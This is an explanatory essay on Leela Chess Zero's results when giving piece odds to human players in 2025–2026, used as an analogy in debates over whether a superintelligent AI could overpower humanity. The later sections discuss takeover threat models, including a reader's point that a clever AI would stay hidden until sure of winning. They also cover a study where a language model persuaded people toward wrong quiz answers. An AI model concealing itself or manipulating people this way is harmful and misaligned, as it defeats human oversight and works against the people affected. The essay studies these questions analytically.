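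Most of these games were very fast. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) complained that blitz and bullet prove nothing because people make silly oversights with so little time, and he wanted games of at least half an hour. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred rating points lower in games that long, but replied that it is hard to persuade titled players to play them for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them.

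On 29 November 2025, 19 players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 38 games, 31 of them at rook odds. The players had 90 minutes each, with 30 seconds added per move, while Leela played at blitz speed on Kaufman's home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. There was prize money, and the setting ruled out cheating.

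| Opponents at rook odds | Leela's wins | Draws | Leela's losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All players (average rating 2166) | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Titled players (rated above 2150) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |

A performance rating is the rating that would predict the score a player got against those opponents. With only 31 games, luck could easily have moved the first figure by more than 100 points in either direction. Most of the players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and may have been better than their ratings. The difference between the two rows fits Kaufman's view that Leela does better against strong opponents, but with so few games it could be luck.

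The losses were rarely due to obvious blunders. Kaufman checked the games with Stockfish and found that nobody had won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, while some players scored 90% to 92% and lost. Leela would slowly reduce its disadvantage until one serious mistake made the game close, and then win through further small ones. (A blunder lowers a player's accuracy as well as his chances, so we should expect the winners to have high figures.)

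Leela won both games at knight odds, including one against the top-rated international master. At two-knight odds it won one game, lost one and drew three, one of the draws because its computer crashed. Kaufman estimated that a fair opponent in a long game would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds. He suspected the figure was about 2000 at two-knight odds against established adults. The rook-odds estimate is based on a few dozen games, but the other two are based on very few.

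In blitz at rook odds, Leela had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. So with the same players and handicap, the favourite depends on the time control. A grandmaster rated 2700 could expect to score about 23% against Leela at rook odds with three minutes on the clock, but 85% to 90% with an hour and a half.

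### The prize matches of 2026

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game match against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without a queen's knight. At first each player had three minutes per game with no added time, or an equivalent time control. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mainly against international masters, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move.

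Titled players then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell and nine international masters failed to win the prize. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, finally won it with a total score of 20–14, after losing overall on his first day. The next best score was 25–32, by the international master Felix Xie.

Xiong's score doesn't prove that he is better than Leela at this handicap. If we ignore draws, an equal player would score at least 20 out of 34 about one time in five. But the results as a whole leave little doubt that most grandmasters would lose such a match. Kaufman estimated Leela's 3+1 performance at about 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move made a real difference.

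When Leela gives queen-for-knight odds, a human who makes no serious mistakes will win, as a contributor to Whittington's thread pointed out. Believing in Leela's strength therefore means expecting the human to make such a mistake, although nobody can say on which move.

The next challenge began on 21 March, with Leela missing both knights and each player having three minutes with no added time. The prize was for the first player to have at least ten wins and an overall lead. Kaufman thought this handicap was slightly larger than the last one, but he again expected that only one of the world's best blitz players could beat Leela. An international master, Kacper Drozdowski, had already beaten Leela convincingly in slower test games.

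### How earlier guesses fared

People have mostly underestimated how well a program could play with fewer pieces. Early in Leela's odds project, its makers estimated Leela's rating at queen-for-knight odds at about 2250 on the Lichess rapid scale. By 2026, Kaufman thought 2800 on the blitz scale was fair. Some of that gap comes from the faster games and the different scale, but much of it comes from specialised training and better search. Before the Lenderman match, the best any engine had done against grandmasters in a knight-odds match at 15+10 was Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

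Piece values have also proved less reliable than they seemed. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) valued a knight at 3.0 points of material and a rook at 4.6, with each point worth roughly 70 rating points. After Jerusalem, Kaufman concluded that giving up a rook was closer to giving up one knight than two. He put the rook's starting value at about 4.0, because the usual values apply to endings. These figures are consistent with his estimate that a knight is worth 1,000 rating points to a master, because that estimate measures the gap between two ordinary players that a knight will cancel, while the 70 points compare one handicap with another against Leela.

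Progress on the rook-odds network had been flat for a year by the time of the Jerusalem event, though search kept improving. No result at any handicap suggests that Leela, playing without a queen, could beat a grandmaster who had 90 minutes to think.

### From the chessboard to the world

The later part of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* asks whether any of this applies outside games. Tessa tells Humman about a book that argues that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone will die. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Humman replies that nothing can be much more intelligent than he is, for the same reason that no one can really be better than he is at chess.

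Tessa answers that his argument would also prove that he is no cleverer than a squirrel. The human brain had to fit through a woman's hips and run on 20 watts, so it would be surprising if brains had reached the limit of what is possible. A machine could be the size of a building, think thousands of times faster than we do, and split into a thousand copies that share everything they learn. When Humman objects that science would still have to wait for experiments, she mentions AlphaFold 3, a program that immediately predicts protein shapes that biologists used to determine through painstaking X-ray work.

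He also expects that a superintelligence would always find it worthwhile to trade with people, since economists have shown that a country can gain from trade even with one that is worse at producing everything. Tessa grants the theorem but says that it ignores the time and effort of dealing with a much weaker partner. Humman had offered to help the visiting master choose his moves, and the master refused. Explaining a position to Humman would have taken the master longer than solving it himself, and he would have had to check Humman's answers.

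She agrees that the master probably has weaknesses, and that other masters might exploit them. Perhaps her most important reply is that this doesn't mean Humman could find them. She thinks humans would be in the same position against a superintelligence.

These arguments make it plausible that agents could be far more capable than humans. They don't show how much that extra ability would help in a conflict, because the outcome also depends on what each side starts with. The AI safety researcher Robert Miles compared fighting a superintelligence to playing chess against a grandmaster, and argued that an amateur can't expect to win, whatever his plan. titotal replied that he could beat a grandmaster, or the chess engine Stockfish, if he had an extra queen. If people discovered a dangerous AI early, it might still depend on them for electricity while every army in the world opposed it.

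He conceded that the real world gives the cleverer side more to work with than chess does, including secrets, new technology and the chance to turn its enemies against one another. One of his readers added that a clever AI wouldn't let anyone discover it until it was sure of winning, so we can't assume that humans would start with the extra queen. Another pointed out that on the harder settings of strategy games, the computer opponents often get far more resources than the player, and people still beat them.

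Leela's results support titotal's general point, since for every handicap, some level of opponent can exploit it, but they badly undermine his estimate of where that level lies. An opponent designed to win from behind is far more dangerous than Stockfish was, and someone who had tested only Stockfish would have felt safe at the wrong handicap. But Leela's designers could play thousands of games against imitation humans and try again whenever a version failed. An AI in a real conflict might have no accurate model of its opponents to practise on and might get only one attempt, though humans would probably get only one too.

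### Pinball and missing information

A more basic objection is that nobody can predict some parts of the world. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group, illustrated this in 2023 with a pinball bouncing between round bumpers. Each bounce multiplies any error about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom (a ten-billionth of a metre) has grown about 244 million times (5¹²), to over two centimetres. That is enough to decide whether the ball hits the next bumper.

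Greater intelligence helps very little in predicting the ball's path. Measuring its position a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. An observer loses 2.3 bits of information about the ball at each bounce (log₂ 5 = 2.3) and can recover them only by looking again.

Good pinball players nevertheless score far more than bad ones. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it, and react when it comes back, rather than trying to predict a long series of bounces. Each time they regain control, the old errors stop mattering. The friend driving to the airport succeeds in much the same way, by responding to each closed road when she reaches it.

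Chaos limits an agent that has to fix its plan in advance more than one that can watch and respond. No one can work out today which small action would make it rain in London on a given day next year. But someone with an umbrella can stay dry without controlling the weather, and a more capable agent may find more ways to reach its goals regardless of what it can't predict.

Missing information sets a similar limit. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have one disease and 30% have another, and nothing visible distinguishes them. The best doctor will be right 70% of the time, and so will a student who knows those figures. The doctor can do better than the student only if she knows of a test that distinguishes the two diseases, or can invent one. If no such test exists, or the patient needs treatment at once, her skill makes no difference to the diagnosis.

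### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think chess is unusual in leaving so much room above human ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that in some important tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and trained people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either of two such tasks: forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they particularly have in mind teams of people with simple software tools.

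Results can refute this claim, though it matters what "meaningfully" means. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose certain events happen 80% of the time. A perfect forecaster who always says 80% will average 0.16, and one who always says 70% will average 0.17. Their scores are almost equal. But if the second sells 70-cent tickets that pay a dollar when the event happens, the first can buy them and make an average of ten cents on each, a return of 14%. A task with little room for better scores may still leave plenty of room for profit.

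The published evidence on forecasting favoured Narayanan and Kapoor when they wrote. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081, better than the best model's 0.101. But the models were improving steadily, and the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in about late 2026. That would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, since they expect AI to stop near the human level. They would be wrong if the models kept improving at the same rate and became much more accurate than the superforecasters.

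In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while a persuader tried to talk them into particular answers. The persuader was either another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model succeeded more often, whether it was arguing for right or wrong answers. People it steered towards wrong answers earned less, so they were acting slightly against their own interests. But the human persuaders weren't trained professionals, and changing someone's mind about a quiz question is much easier than changing it about their savings or their vote.

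The chess results of 2026 are a reason to distrust confident judgements about how close people are to a limit, though they don't show that elections are predictable. Strong players had centuries of experience with odds games and still misjudged what was possible without a queen. But chess has no hidden information or dice, so the room for improvement was real. In forecasting, some of the apparent room for improvement may not exist, and nobody knows how much.

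A small advantage in persuasion could also matter a lot if an AI used it often enough. Suppose a trained campaigner changes the votes of 1.5% of the people she talks to, and an AI changes those of 2%. In a study with 200 conversations each, the campaigner would win over about three people and the AI about four, too small a difference to show which was more persuasive. But if each talked to ten million voters, the AI would change 50,000 more votes, which is enough to decide a close election.
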